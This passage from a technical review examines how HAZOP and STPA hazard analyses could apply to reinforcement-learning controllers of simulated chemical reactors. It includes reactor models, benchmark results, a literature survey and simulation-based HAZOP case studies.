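# STPA and HAZOP studies of reinforcement-learning controllers on simulated chemical processes

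## HAZOP, STPA and reinforcement-learning control of a simulated reactor

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out, before any accident, how a system could injure someone or destroy something. The chemical industry's usual method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method that starts from a system's controllers rather than from its pipes and vessels. Both methods developed around control logic written by people. Over roughly the last decade, process engineering researchers have also begun to train controllers by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program controls a simulated plant by trial and error and adjusts itself to raise a numerical reward. Applying hazard analysis to such a controller raises the questions of whether a structured method can find its dangerous behaviour and whether engineers can use the findings to limit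 what it does.

### HAZOP

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI devised HAZOP in the early to mid-1960s. Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP* that it is now central to the hazard analyses that US process-safety rules and the European Seveso directives require. A team from different disciplines divides the plant drawing into nodes, each a vessel or a stretch of pipe with a stated design intention. At each node the team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with process parameters such as flow, temperature and pressure to form deviations such as "no flow". For every deviation that makes physical sense, the team records its possible causes, its consequences and the safeguards that protect against it.

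An invented row for a cooled reactor shows the format:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Cooling-water line to the jacket of a reactor with a heat-releasing reaction |
| Guide word and parameter | Less, flow |
| Deviation | Cooling-water flow below its design value |
| Causes | Pump trips; strainer blocks; valve sticks; temperature controller asks for too little water |
| Consequence | Reactor heats up, the reaction speeds up, the vessel may burst |
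| Safeguards | High-temperature alarm; independent trip that stops the feed; relief valve |
| Action | Check that the trip stops the feed early enough |

This row lists the controller as one of four causes, and the worksheet has no column for why it might command too little water. For a conventional control loop, writing "controller fails" is usually enough, but a trained controller can command too little water even when nothing is broken.

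HAZOP has other limits well known to practitioners. Brainstorming is tiring, so the recommended practice is to limit sessions to half a day, and plants usually have to repeat the study every five years. Pasman and Rogers add that even a careful study cannot guarantee covering every scenario, and that the method represents human error and organisational failure poorly.

### STPA and the reactor with two valves

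STPA is based on Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Thomas's exercise in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* applies an earlier layout of the same procedure to a chemical reactor. A toxic catalyst flows into the vessel, the reaction produces heat and pressure, and water and a condenser provide cooling.

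A loss is anything the people responsible find unacceptable. The two losses in this exercise are deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. A hazard is a system state that the designers can control and that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The hazards here are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to produce the product.

The analyst then draws a diagram of who commands what. An operator starts and stops the process through a computer, which opens and closes a water valve and a catalyst valve, and information about the plant flows back up the hierarchy. The diagram leaves out pumps, flanges and pipe diameters.

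The third step takes each command in turn and asks when it would be unsafe to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each unsafe control action (UCA) needs four parts: the controller, whether it gave the command or not, the command itself, and the context that makes this dangerous. "The computer closes the water valve" is no UCA. It becomes one with the words "while the catalyst valve is open". Thomas arrives at ten:

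| Computer's command | Withheld | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close water valve | – | While catalyst valve is open | Before catalyst valve closes | – |
| Open water valve | When catalyst valve is open | – | More than X seconds after catalyst valve opens | While catalyst valve is open |
| Open catalyst valve | – | When water valve is not open | More than X seconds before water valve opens | – |
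| Close catalyst valve | When water valve is closed | – | More than X seconds after water valve closes | When water valve is closed |

Reversing a UCA gives a safety constraint: the computer must open the water valve within X seconds whenever the catalyst valve is open. Such constraints can be used to design reward penalties and shields, which are components that block or replace an unsafe action. The exercise doesn't give a value for X, which depends on how fast the reactor heats without cooling. STPA cannot calculate this, so it has to come from plant data or a process model. Simulation-based HAZOP uses such a model to quantify deviations and consequences.

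In the last step, the analyst looks for reasons the computer might open the catalyst valve while the water valve is shut. Thomas separates the controller's control algorithm (the rule that picks a command) from its process model (its internal picture of the plant's state). The algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right but rely on a false process model because a sensor failed or a reading arrived late. The analyst also has to consider a correct command that never takes effect, for example because the valve sticks.

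It is hard to judge from its teachers' material how much better STPA works than older methods. Thomas lists comparisons in which STPA found everything in an existing fault tree and more. For a blood gas analyser, an earlier failure-mode analysis had found 75 accident causes, and a student using STPA found 175. These examples come from an advocate, and none involves a chemical plant or names HAZOP as the rival method. They support using STPA on software-heavy systems but don't settle whether it would do better than a good HAZOP team on a reactor.

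### Process safety as a control problem

In her 2011 book, as Pasman and Rogers summarise it, Leveson argues more broadly that examining the parts one by one cannot identify all the ways equipment, people and software might fail together. She treats safety as a property of the whole system. Each level of an organisation, from the board down to the control loop, constrains the level below it and receives information back. An accident means that some level did not enforce a constraint, even if all the components worked as designed. In 2014 Leveson and the chemical engineer George Stephanopoulos presented this view to the process industries in an *AIChE Journal* article, *A System-Theoretic, Control-Inspired View and Approach to Process Safety*.

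The position matters for learned controllers because it affects what counts as a change to the plant. If an operator replaces a conventional temperature controller with a trained neural network and changes nothing else, the drawing stays the same, and so does the list of HAZOP nodes and deviations. On the control view, however, the operator has replaced the one component that determines whether the plant's safety constraints hold, so the analyst has to go through the unsafe control actions and their causes again.

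### The example reactor

Most studies of learned process control use a continuous stirred-tank reactor (CSTR) somewhere: a well-mixed vessel with a constant feed and a constant outflow. In the version that serves as the worked example from here on, a substance A turns into B and releases heat, and a cooling jacket carries the heat away. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a benchmark suite for RL in process control, describe it with two balances. With the Arrhenius rate constant written out, the mass balance is

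$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = \frac{q}{V}\,(C_{Af} - C_A) - k(T)\,C_A, \qquad k(T) = k_0\,e^{-E_A/RT}$$

and the energy balance is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{q}{V}\,(T_f - T) + \frac{-\Delta H_R}{\rho C_p}\,k(T)\,C_A + \frac{UA}{\rho C_p V}\,(T_c - T)$$

In the first line, the feed and the reaction change the concentration of A. In the second, the feed, the heat of reaction and the coolant change the temperature. The controller can set only the coolant temperature $T_c$.

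PC-Gym's authors take the reactor from standard textbooks and print no table of its constants. The usual values appear in a teaching notebook, *07.04 Simulation of an Exothermic CSTR*, which draws them from the process-control textbook by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle, one of the books that PC-Gym cites:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feed flow rate | $q$ | 100 L/min |
| Reactor volume | $V$ | 100 L |
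| Feed concentration | $C_{Af}$ | 1.0 mol/L |
| Feed temperature | $T_f$ | 350 K |
| Rate constant prefactor | $k_0$ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per min |
| Activation energy | $E_A$ | 72,750 J/mol |
| Gas constant | $R$ | 8.314 J/(mol K) |
| Heat of reaction | $\Delta H_R$ | −50,000 J/mol |
| Density | $\rho$ | 1,000 g/L |
| Heat capacity | $C_p$ | 0.239 J/(g K) |
| Heat transfer coefficient × area | $UA$ | 50,000 J/(min K) |
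| Coolant temperature | $T_c$ | 300 K (the manipulated variable) |

The same feed conditions and heat of reaction appear in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (2023), where an RL controller sets the coolant temperature, and in *Koopman–Lyapunov and Koopman–Riccati Controller Synthesis* (2026), which tests controllers that do not use RL.

With the coolant at 300 K, the reactor has a steady state at 350 K and 0.5 mol/L of A. The rate constant there is almost exactly 1 per minute, so the reaction uses up 0.5 mol/L of A each minute and the feed replaces it. The reaction heats the vessel by about 105 K per minute, and the coolant cools it at the same rate. The feed is also at 350 K, so it doesn't change the temperature.

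The balance is unstable. If the reactor warms by one kelvin, heating from the reaction rises by about 7.5 K per minute, while the coolant and feed together remove only about 3.1 K per minute more. The faster reaction also uses up A, but not quickly enough to restore the balance, so the temperature keeps climbing and thermal runaway begins. Linearising the two equations gives one positive eigenvalue of about 2.8 per minute, so a small deviation doubles roughly every 15 seconds.

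The same equations have two more steady states at this coolant temperature: a cool, stable one near 324 K and 0.88 mol/L, and a hot one near 370 K and 0.21 mol/L. LearnChemE's *Multiple Steady States in a Non-Isothermal CSTR* explains that, in general, the middle of three steady states is unstable, so any disturbance drives the reactor away from it. The hot state can also be unstable, as Shacham, Brauner and Cutlip point out in *Exothermic CSTRs*, although textbook plots often suggest that it is safe to settle in. It is unstable with the values above, and small deviations around 370 K grow into oscillations.

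The coolant range matters just as much. If the coolant warms slowly from 300 K, the cool steady state disappears at about 303 K, leaving only a hot one. PC-Gym's documentation page for the reactor, *Continuously Stirred Tank Reactor*, gives a coolant range of 290 to 302 K. If the suite uses the textbook constants, that upper limit is about 1 K below the temperature at which the cool steady state disappears. An unsafe control action on this plant can therefore be as small as setting the coolant a couple of kelvins too high for too long.

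### A policy as the controller

In RL terms, the reactor's state is its concentration and temperature, and the action is the coolant temperature. The reward is a number that the simulator returns after each action, here the negative squared distance between the measured value and its set-point. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected sum of rewards over an episode of $T$ steps,

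$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,\right]$$

where $r_1$ is the reward after the first action and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum contains no term for danger. In the first CSTR task in *PC-Gym* the only set-points are concentrations between 0.85 and 0.9 mol/L, on the cool and stable branch, so a high temperature costs the policy reward only in so far as it spoils the concentration.

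Training there runs for 50,000 steps, in episodes of 60 steps that each last 25 simulated minutes. The controller therefore acts every 25 seconds, which is frequent enough on the cool branch, but at the unstable point a small deviation would more than triple between actions.

Much of the difficulty in analysing a policy arises in the last step of STPA, where Thomas's questions assume a control algorithm and a process model that the analyst can examine separately. An engineer can read the logic of a valve interlock, or the three gains of a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard industrial loop. A policy network trained without a model of the plant has only weights, with no readable rule such as "open the water first" and no stored variable that records whether the water is on. If the network picks a dangerous coolant temperature, the analyst cannot easily tell whether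 the cause is a bad rule or an incorrect model of the plant. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) also notes that standard RL formulations do not inherently provide the stability guarantees on which process engineers rely.

The other difficulty is that a policy's behaviour depends on the conditions it was trained on. In the *PC-Gym* paper, Bloor and colleagues trained two policies, one with soft actor-critic (SAC) and one with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), to hold the CSTR at 340 K while the feed temperature jumped from 350 K to a random value between 330 and 370 K. Over ten disturbances from the training range, SAC did better, with an average shortfall against an ideal controller with perfect foresight of 76.58 on a normalised scale, compared with 138.97 for DDPG. When the feed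 temperature jumped to 375 K, five kelvins outside the range, the SAC policy overreacted and the reactor temperature spiked. SAC then did worse than DDPG, with a shortfall of 525.08 compared with 408.3.

The textbook constants suggest why such a small step outside the training range could matter. At 340 K the reactor is already on its unstable branch. Holding it there with the feed at 375 K requires coolant about 12 K colder, while the worst case in training required less than 10 K of extra cooling. In this test, good results inside the training range did not predict which policy would be safer just outside it, but one disturbance on one simulated reactor can't show how often such reversals happen.

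Anyone with access to the network can still inspect the policy by feeding it a grid of concentrations and temperatures and recording the coolant setting it returns for each. With two state variables, the whole policy fits on one plot. A distillation column may have hundreds, so the analyst has to choose which states to test.

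## Which published studies combine hazard analysis, a learned controller and a chemical process

To show whether HAZOP or STPA can identify the dangerous behaviour of a trained process controller, a published study must apply a recognised hazard analysis to a learned controller that runs a simulated chemical process.

The recognised hazard analysis methods include HAZOP, STPA and control HAZOP (CHAZOP), which applies guide words to the control system's own signals, hardware and software. Penalising a policy for exceeding a reactor temperature limit does not count as hazard analysis if the researcher chose the limit without analysing hazards. A neural network that learned by copying another controller counts as a learned controller, even if it was trained without a reward. A controller that engineers trained on a simulator and then moved to a working column also qualifies.

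Searches in late 2026 found no study that combines hazard analysis, a learned controller and a chemical process. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv and three of the open web combined HAZOP, CHAZOP or STPA with terms for RL, neural or AI controllers. Two more web searches concerned a Japanese guideline on AI in plants. None of the searches paired RL with safety instrumented systems (the independent trips that shut a plant down) or with layers of protection (a way of checking that a plant has enough independent safeguards), and none covered thesis databases. They could easily have missed a doctoral thesis or a company's conference paper.

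### Studies that pass two tests

Researchers have carried out hazard analyses of learned controllers, but for systems other than chemical processes. The closest is probably an insulin pump. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to an RL algorithm that doses insulin in an artificial pancreas. Like a reactor controller, the algorithm adjusts a flow in response to a measured concentration, and it cannot take back a dose that is too large. The lead author, who knew STPA, worked with two RL experts, one of whom developed insulin-dosing algorithms and had worked extensively with physicians. The three met bi-weekly from February to August 2023 and worked on two analyses. They left out operational settings because RL insulin dosing was still at the research stage. Nobody could yet contribute the operating experience that a plant operator brings to a HAZOP.

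Hobbs (2022) and six co-authors went further in deriving constraints from hazards, for a deep-RL autopilot that flies an unmanned wingman in formation with a manned aircraft. They identified accidents, hazards and safety constraints, drew a control diagram of the ground station, flight lead and wingman, and looked for unsafe control actions in their interactions. The constraints feed a run-time assurance system, a kind of shield, which prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The missing study would do the same for a reactor, with a temperature limit in place of the permitted area. *RL-STPA* (2026) and *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adapt STPA itself to learned systems. Qi and colleagues tried their extended method, DeepSTPA, on autonomous emergency braking.

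Other studies apply hazard analysis to chemical processes but do not include a learned controller. Janošovský, Danko and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a Software Tool for Hazard Identification Based on Process Simulation*, built a HAZOP tool on the commercial simulator Aspen HYSYS. Engineers have also written constraints from a HAZOP into model predictive control (MPC), which optimises over a process model and needs no trial-and-error training.

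The remaining studies test learned controllers on simulated plants without a hazard analysis. *Neural Network Based Explicit MPC for Chemical Reactor Control* (2019) is a simple example. It builds an MPC controller from a linearised reactor model, generates training examples and fits a neural network whose output is the manipulated variable. The resulting controller takes up less than 7 kB and runs in milliseconds on a small processor. The paper reports satisfactory performance from several starting conditions and with an artificial disturbance. This is a reasonable test of whether the controller holds its set-point. A HAZOP worksheet would have added cases such as a frozen concentration reading or coolant that stops flowing.

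Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) proposed a form of Q-learning (an RL method that estimates the long-term value of each action) meant to satisfy safety constraints with high probability, because they saw RL's inability to do so as the main reason industry had hardly adopted RL. Their method takes these constraints as given. *Integration of resilience engineering and reinforcement learning in chemical process safety* (2024) is closer to safety engineering, but resilience engineering is the study of how systems withstand and recover from upsets, not a hazard analysis method like HAZOP or STPA.

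### RL on working distillation columns

The nearest case found comes from industry. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples*, published in March 2021 by Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, gives seven worked examples of AI in plants. One is an RL system that Yokogawa and JSR developed for a distillation column. The developers trained the policy on a process simulator and tested it on a year of data from the actual equipment. The system uses quantities such as feed and temperature to suggest energy-saving operating values, which an operator accepts or rejects.

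The developers assessed the system using the council's method, set out in *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). They first stated what the whole system must achieve, then translated this into requirements on the learned component and gave each requirement a level. The method has four levels for avoiding risk and three for performance, which determine how strict the rules on training data, model testing and operation are. For the column, the requirement to stay within the equipment's safe operating specifications became a limit on the range of values the policy may output.

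This resembles the step from hazard to safety constraint, but a fixed output range is the same in every context. In the example reactor with the textbook constants, suppose the policy raises the coolant from 300 K to 302 K, the top of the range in the PC-Gym benchmark. On the cool branch, at 324 K, the reactor warms to about 329 K and settles. At the unstable point, at 350 K, the same change heats the reactor by about 4 K per minute at first and starts a runaway. The range limit permits the change in both cases. An unsafe control action in STPA would have to include the reactor's state, as in "the controller raises the coolant above 300 K while the reactor is at 350 K."

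Another of the seven examples, by ENEOS and Preferred Networks, covers a controller that learned from historical data by supervised learning rather than RL and sends its output straight to the plant. The controller has to display a warning when the plant enters conditions outside its training data, and the developers have to keep the rate of missed warnings below a set level. In the PC-Gym test where a 375 K feed upset the SAC policy, a working check of this kind would have warned that the feed was hotter than any in training.

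The AI reliability assessment does not replace a HAZOP, and the ministries do not claim that it does. The 2021 edition of the guidelines clarified how the assessment relates to HAZOP and to failure mode and effects analysis, according to *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, a summary from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency. The guidelines cover harm from wrong outputs of the learned component. For harm from the accompanying changes to equipment and procedures, the Liaison Council refers plant owners to ordinary change management. The published summary of the Yokogawa and JSR case contains no HAZOP worksheet or UCA table.

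Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Yokogawa-sponsored article, may be a later account of the same project. It covers a butadiene purification column at ENEOS Materials where operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. Engineers trained the policy on a dynamic simulator, and operators then spent six months reviewing its suggestions and entering the accepted ones by hand. In early 2022, the policy controlled the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. The company reports about 40% less steam use than under manual control and more than four years of routine operation since.

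Rule-based limits constrain the policy, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch the policy off. Control Global mentions no HAZOP. A butadiene plant very likely had one, but it is unclear whether anyone revisited it when the policy began controlling the valves. The operating record doesn't show whether they did. The figures come from the companies involved, and four uneventful years on one column provide little evidence about rare events, particularly without a count of how often the limits or interlocks were triggered.

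Companies may well be doing such analyses without publishing them. *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes a roundtable where participants considered it promising to apply a HAZOP approach, with the software developer in the room, when deploying AI in plant control. They cautioned that this takes a lot of the developer's time and might be hard to repeat at scale. The report names no plant and includes no worksheet. Participants also noted that the UK had no regulatory framework for judging the safety of such systems, so British operators had no standard procedure to follow.

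The table sets the nearest studies against the three tests.

| Study | Recognised hazard analysis | Learned controller | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Silos to Systems* | STPA | RL | No: insulin dosing |
| Hobbs and co-authors | STPA | Deep RL | No: formation flight |
| *RL-STPA* | Adapted STPA | RL | No |
| Qi and colleagues | STPA and DeepSTPA | System with learned components | No: emergency braking |
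| Janošovský and colleagues | HAZOP | No | Yes, in Aspen HYSYS |
| *Neural Network Based Explicit MPC for Chemical Reactor Control* | No | Neural network trained from MPC | Yes, simulated reactor |
| Pan and colleagues | No: constraints given in advance | Q-learning | Yes |
| *Integration of resilience engineering and reinforcement learning in chemical process safety* | No: resilience engineering | RL | Yes |
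| Liaison Council, Yokogawa and JSR case | No: AI reliability assessment | RL, advising an operator | Yes, simulator and real column |
| Control Global, ENEOS Materials case | None mentioned | RL, in direct control | Yes, simulator and real column |

### When AI does the HAZOP

Searches for HAZOP and AI also return work in which AI performs the analysis. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin describe a workflow that drafts about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, from deviations to recommendations, for experts to review. They compare language models and workflow designs, relying on expert judgement of the results because too few industrial worksheets are available to researchers for direct validation. If a company did a HAZOP of a learned controller, researchers would be unlikely to see it for the same reason.

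Neural networks have also been used to support the hazard analysis itself. *Artificial intelligence in process safety and risk management*, by Ziani, Hassall and colleagues, reports a case study of a styrene polymerisation plant with 37,170 simulated deviations, in which neural networks predicted how severe the consequences would be. The study includes a hazard analysis and a simulated chemical process, but its neural networks don't control the plant. The same chapter credits AI-driven STPA and fault detection with cutting accident rates by up to 50%, but that number deserves little weight because the chapter doesn't describe the study behind it. Inductive Automation's *SCADA Aids New Approach to Process Safety Studies and Training* covers a doctoral project by Reyhane Mokhtarname that also combines process simulators and neural networks to improve HAZOP. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Adding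 AI to process safety* covers Schneider Electric's software for simulating hazards and generating protective mechanisms against them.

If a language model leaves a row out of a hazard analysis table, the human team can add it before the plant starts up, but a learned controller's mistake goes straight to a valve unless something blocks it. Drafting the table faster with a language model does not make the controller easier to analyse, because the plant drawing does not show in which states a particular policy would command too little cooling water.

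### What the reviews cover

Reviews of RL in process control treat safety mainly as constraint satisfaction. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a section on safe RL with deterministic and probabilistic constraints. Its abstract lists sampling efficiency, generalisability, uncertainty and observability as outstanding challenges, but not hazard identification.

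In their 2025 survey, Bloor and colleagues write the safety requirement as a chance constraint,

$$\mathbb{P}\left[x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t\right] \ge 1 - \delta_t$$

where $x_t$ is the plant's state at step $t$, $\mathbb{X}_t$ is the set of permitted states and $\delta_t$ is the accepted probability of leaving that set. Their example is keeping a temperature below a critical value. They also warn that a common RL formulation satisfies constraints only on average, which is typically not enough for engineering systems.

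Even under the stricter version, with $\delta_t$ at 1% and an episode of 60 steps, as in PC-Gym, a policy could meet the constraint at every step and still leave the permitted set in about 45% of episodes, if violations at different steps were independent. Someone also has to decide what belongs in $\mathbb{X}_t$, and a hazard analysis is the systematic way to do that. Changing $\delta_t$ cannot compensate for an overlooked hazard, such as a stuck coolant valve.

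*Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (posted June 2026) reviews how AI and digital twins (process models kept up to date with live plant data) could support expert-led HAZOP. It treats AI as an aid to the analysis rather than as the system being analysed. The review concludes that most implementations are still concepts, prototypes or limited pilots, with little evidence of long-term industrial validation. It did not formally score study quality, but it gave more weight to studies with industrial validation, so it did not reach this conclusion by ignoring the best evidence.

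That conclusion concerns AI used to assist analysts and monitor plants. The search covered work from 2000 to 2026 in four databases, and its listed terms include "neural network" and "large language model" but not "reinforcement learning". Studies qualified only if they addressed AI-assisted HAZOP, digital-twin monitoring, hybrid physics and data models, or explainable AI. A paper applying HAZOP to an RL reactor controller would have matched the hazard terms but could still have fallen outside all four categories.

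## Running HAZOP deviations through a process simulator

A HAZOP worksheet can list "higher feed temperature" without specifying how much higher. In simulation-based HAZOP, engineers give each deviation a size, run it through a model of the plant and identify the consequence from the result. The studies found so far do this for processes without controllers and for conventional controllers. Training an RL controller also requires a simulated plant, so one model could serve both purposes, and a deviation that tests a conventional controller can also test an RL policy.

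### From guide word to constraint

One row for the example reactor shows the steps. The node is the feed line, the parameter is temperature and the guide word is "higher". Suppose the coolant stays at 300 K and the reactor starts in its cool steady state. The two balances with the textbook constants then give these results, worked out for this example and not taken from a published study:

| Feed temperature | Deviation | Consequence |
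|---|---|---|
| 350 K | None | Reactor stays near 324 K |
| 355 K | +5 K | Reactor warms to about 330 K and settles |
| 360 K | +10 K | Reactor runs away from the cool state; the only steady state left, near 378 K, is unstable, so the temperature keeps swinging |

The cool steady state disappears when the feed reaches about 357 K. A team that simulated only a 5 K rise in feed temperature would record harmless warming and miss the disappearance, so the size of the deviation matters as much as the guide word. One sensible size is the largest error the feed heater could produce.

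The last step turns the consequence into a constraint. In the energy balance, one kelvin of feed temperature has the same effect as about half a kelvin of coolant temperature, and the cool steady state exists only while

$$T_f + 2.09\,T_c < 984\ \text{K}$$

With the feed at 360 K, the coolant has to stay below about 298 K, compared with 303 K at the normal feed temperature. The limit on the controller's action depends on context, as it does in an STPA unsafe control action (UCA). The inequality behind these limits assumes slow changes. A sudden jump in feed temperature could cause runaway somewhat before the coolant reaches the limit, which only a dynamic simulation would show.

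The HAZOP tool that Janošovský and colleagues built on Aspen HYSYS automates most of this. It turns the guide words "none", "more", "less" and "reverse" into numerical changes, simulates each one and stores the resulting steady state. A second module searches the stored results for signs of runaway and for values beyond user-set limits. In their model of a propylene glycol reactor, the limit was 97 °C, at which much of the reaction mixture evaporates. The reactor exceeded this limit when the cooling-water flow fell by 34% or more. The matching constraint is to keep the flow above about two thirds of its design value.

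A deviation can also cause damage far from where it starts. *Implementation of Dynamic Simulation to Study the Deviation Consequences* (Murillo, Olivier-Maget and Gabas, 2019) follows deviations through a simulated cumene plant with a reactor and three distillation columns. Without a simulator, a HAZOP team working node by node has to trace such effects from memory and judgement.

*Process Hazard Analysis Based on Modeling and Simulation Tools* (De Azevedo, de Souza and Pinto, 2022) compares simulations of equipment malfunctions in a propene polymerisation reactor with the judgement of two HAZOP teams. In 60% of the cases where a team's judgement differed significantly from the simulation, the team had doubted its own answer and recommended a simulation. In the other 40%, it apparently saw no need for one. The teams were better at predicting later events, including the restart after a failure.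 De Azevedo and colleagues concluded that they should also have simulated the step back from the malfunction to the normal value.

### Why several steady states matter

The step back matters because a plant with several steady states may not return to the one it left. Janošovský and colleagues found this in their other test case, an ammonia plant whose synthesis loop they modelled on one involved in an industrial accident. They ran the feed-temperature deviations in descending order and then in ascending order. When the feed temperature fell by 25% or more, the reactor dropped to a state in which it produced almost no ammonia. Bringing the temperature back to its design value did not restart the reaction. Operators would have to start the reactor up again, so a worksheet row that ends with "restore feed temperature" would be wrong for this plant.

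Multiple steady states can also make the simulator return false results. In the propylene glycol model, the HYSYS solver could not find a solution in the region with several steady states, so it switched the reaction off and solved the remaining equations. This put the simulated reactor below the freezing point of its contents. Janošovský and colleagues recognised the error and treated those results as hypothetical. If an RL training run called the same simulator thousands of times and nobody looked at individual results, the error could easily go unnoticed. The policy might then learn to treat a dangerous region as cold and safe.

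### Testing the process before the controller

Several of the same researchers, from the Slovak University of Technology, extended the method to control systems. In *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018) argue that simulating only the controlled plant can hide whether a dangerous result came from the disturbance itself or from the controller making a manageable disturbance worse. They run each deviation twice, first with the process's cooling flow held constant and then with its basic controller switched on. The title refers to layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which counts basic process control as the first of several layers between a disturbance and an accident.

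Their test plant is a 2 m³ CSTR in which propylene oxide and water react to form propylene glycol. It normally runs at a stable 86 °C and converts 92% of the water, and again 97 °C is the limit. The controller is a proportional-integral (PI) loop, which adjusts the cooling-water flow according to the current temperature error and the error accumulated so far:

$$MI(t) = MI_0 + k_c\,e(t) + \frac{k_c}{\tau_I}\int_0^t e(t)\,dt, \qquad e(t) = T(t) - T_{SP}$$

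Here $MI$ is the cooling flow, $MI_0$ its default value and $T_{SP}$ the set-point of 86 °C. The tuning gave a gain $k_c$ of 0.2 and an integral time $\tau_I$ of 12.5.

Danko and colleagues chose four changes in the propylene oxide flow at which the system's stability changes. A follow-up, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2019), in *Use of LOPA and HAZOP Concepts for Complex Automated Hazard Identification*, gave each one a risk score based on impact and likelihood:

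| Propylene oxide flow | Process alone | With PI controller | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | No serious consequence | Returns to set-point | 3 |
| +66% | Oscillates | Returns to set-point | 3 |
| +120% | Drops to a cooler steady state | Controller makes matters worse; short-term oscillations | 6 |
| −17% | No oscillation reported | Controller starts oscillations that do not die out | 24 |

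The smallest of the four deviations, a modest shortfall of reactant, has by far the highest score. A team might well have concentrated on too much reactant and passed over the shortfall. It might also have listed the cooling loop as a safeguard in that row, as the 2019 paper by Danko and colleagues does in its HAZOP table, even though the loop's controller causes the hazard.

To explain the result, they drew a map with propylene oxide flow on one axis and cooling flow on the other. Bifurcation analysis, which finds the conditions where steady states appear, vanish or change stability, divides the map into six regions: two stable, two oscillating and two unstable. Only one of the stable regions gives an economic conversion. The deviation changes the propylene oxide flow, and the controller then changes the cooling flow. At a deviation of −17%, the controller's correction moved the plant into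 an oscillating region.

The demonstration covers only one reactor, one PI tuning and four deviations that the researchers picked because they expected trouble there. It shows that a conventional loop with two tuning parameters can turn small disturbances into large ones on a plant with a single steady state at its design point. It doesn't show how often controllers do this.

### Where a learned controller would fit

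For a learned controller, the engineer would replace the PI equation for the cooling flow with a policy $\pi(x)$, where $x$ holds the temperature and any other measurements the network receives, and run the same four deviations again. The results for the process alone would still hold, because they do not depend on the controller. After each retraining, the engineer would need to repeat only the runs with the controller, which is far less work than a new HAZOP. None of the studies found has done this with a trained policy. The PC-Gym test with a 375 K feed came close, since it amounts to one deviation of a specified size, "higher feed temperature, +25 K". However, it covered the controlled plant but not the process alone, and it was run to test generalisation rather than as part of a HAZOP.

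The bifurcation map shows how the plant behaves at a constant cooling flow. A fast controller can hold a reactor at a point that would be unstable without it, so when a policy is in control, the map shows what would happen if the policy's output froze. At the example reactor's unstable point of 350 K, with the coolant stuck at 300 K, an error of 0.1 K would grow to about 10 K in less than two minutes. The deviations should therefore include "no change in controller output". Its consequence depends on where the policy runs the plant, so it could differ greatly between two policies with the same average reward.

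For the −17% deviation, Danko and colleagues recommend reconsidering the cooling system and implementing an advanced control strategy. A learned controller would be one candidate, so a HAZOP finding might lead a plant owner to install one. The new controller would then need to pass the test that the PI loop failed.

The policy might also choose the 86 °C set-point and leave the PI loop to track it, instead of replacing the loop. In their *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor and colleagues expect RL to succeed by augmenting classical control rather than replacing it. With this arrangement, an engineer would first test the process alone, then the process with the PI loop, and then the process with both the loop and the policy. Otherwise, the engineer could blame the policy for oscillations that the PI loop causes at any set-point.

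### A predictive controller with a constraint from HAZOP

Marques and Alvarez (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Safety Constraint Embedded in Hazard and Operability Study*, used the procedure to produce a working safety constraint. Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC) and involves no learning, but the study is the closest published example found of going from a HAZOP guide word to a controller on a simulated chemical plant.

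The plant is a 3,000 L CSTR that makes polystyrene. Its feeds enter at 330 K and consist of styrene, benzene as the solvent, and an initiator that starts the polymer chains. A jacket with fluid entering at 295 K removes the heat. The controller sets the initiator flow and the jacket flow to regulate the reactor temperature and the product's viscosity.

Marques and Alvarez simulated three deviations without the controller: higher feed temperature, higher initiator concentration and higher jacket inlet temperature. Each one heated the reactor. From the results they built a safety index,

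$$S(x) = 200\left(\frac{T}{T_{ss}}\right)^2 + 100\left(\frac{T_C}{T_{C,ss}}\right)^2 + 25\left(\frac{\eta}{\eta_{ss}}\right)^2 \le 320$$

where $T$ is the reactor temperature, $T_C$ the jacket temperature and $\eta$ the viscosity. The subscript $ss$ marks the steady-state values, which are 323.5 K, 305.2 K and 3.89. Marques and Alvarez write that they set the weights and the threshold empirically.

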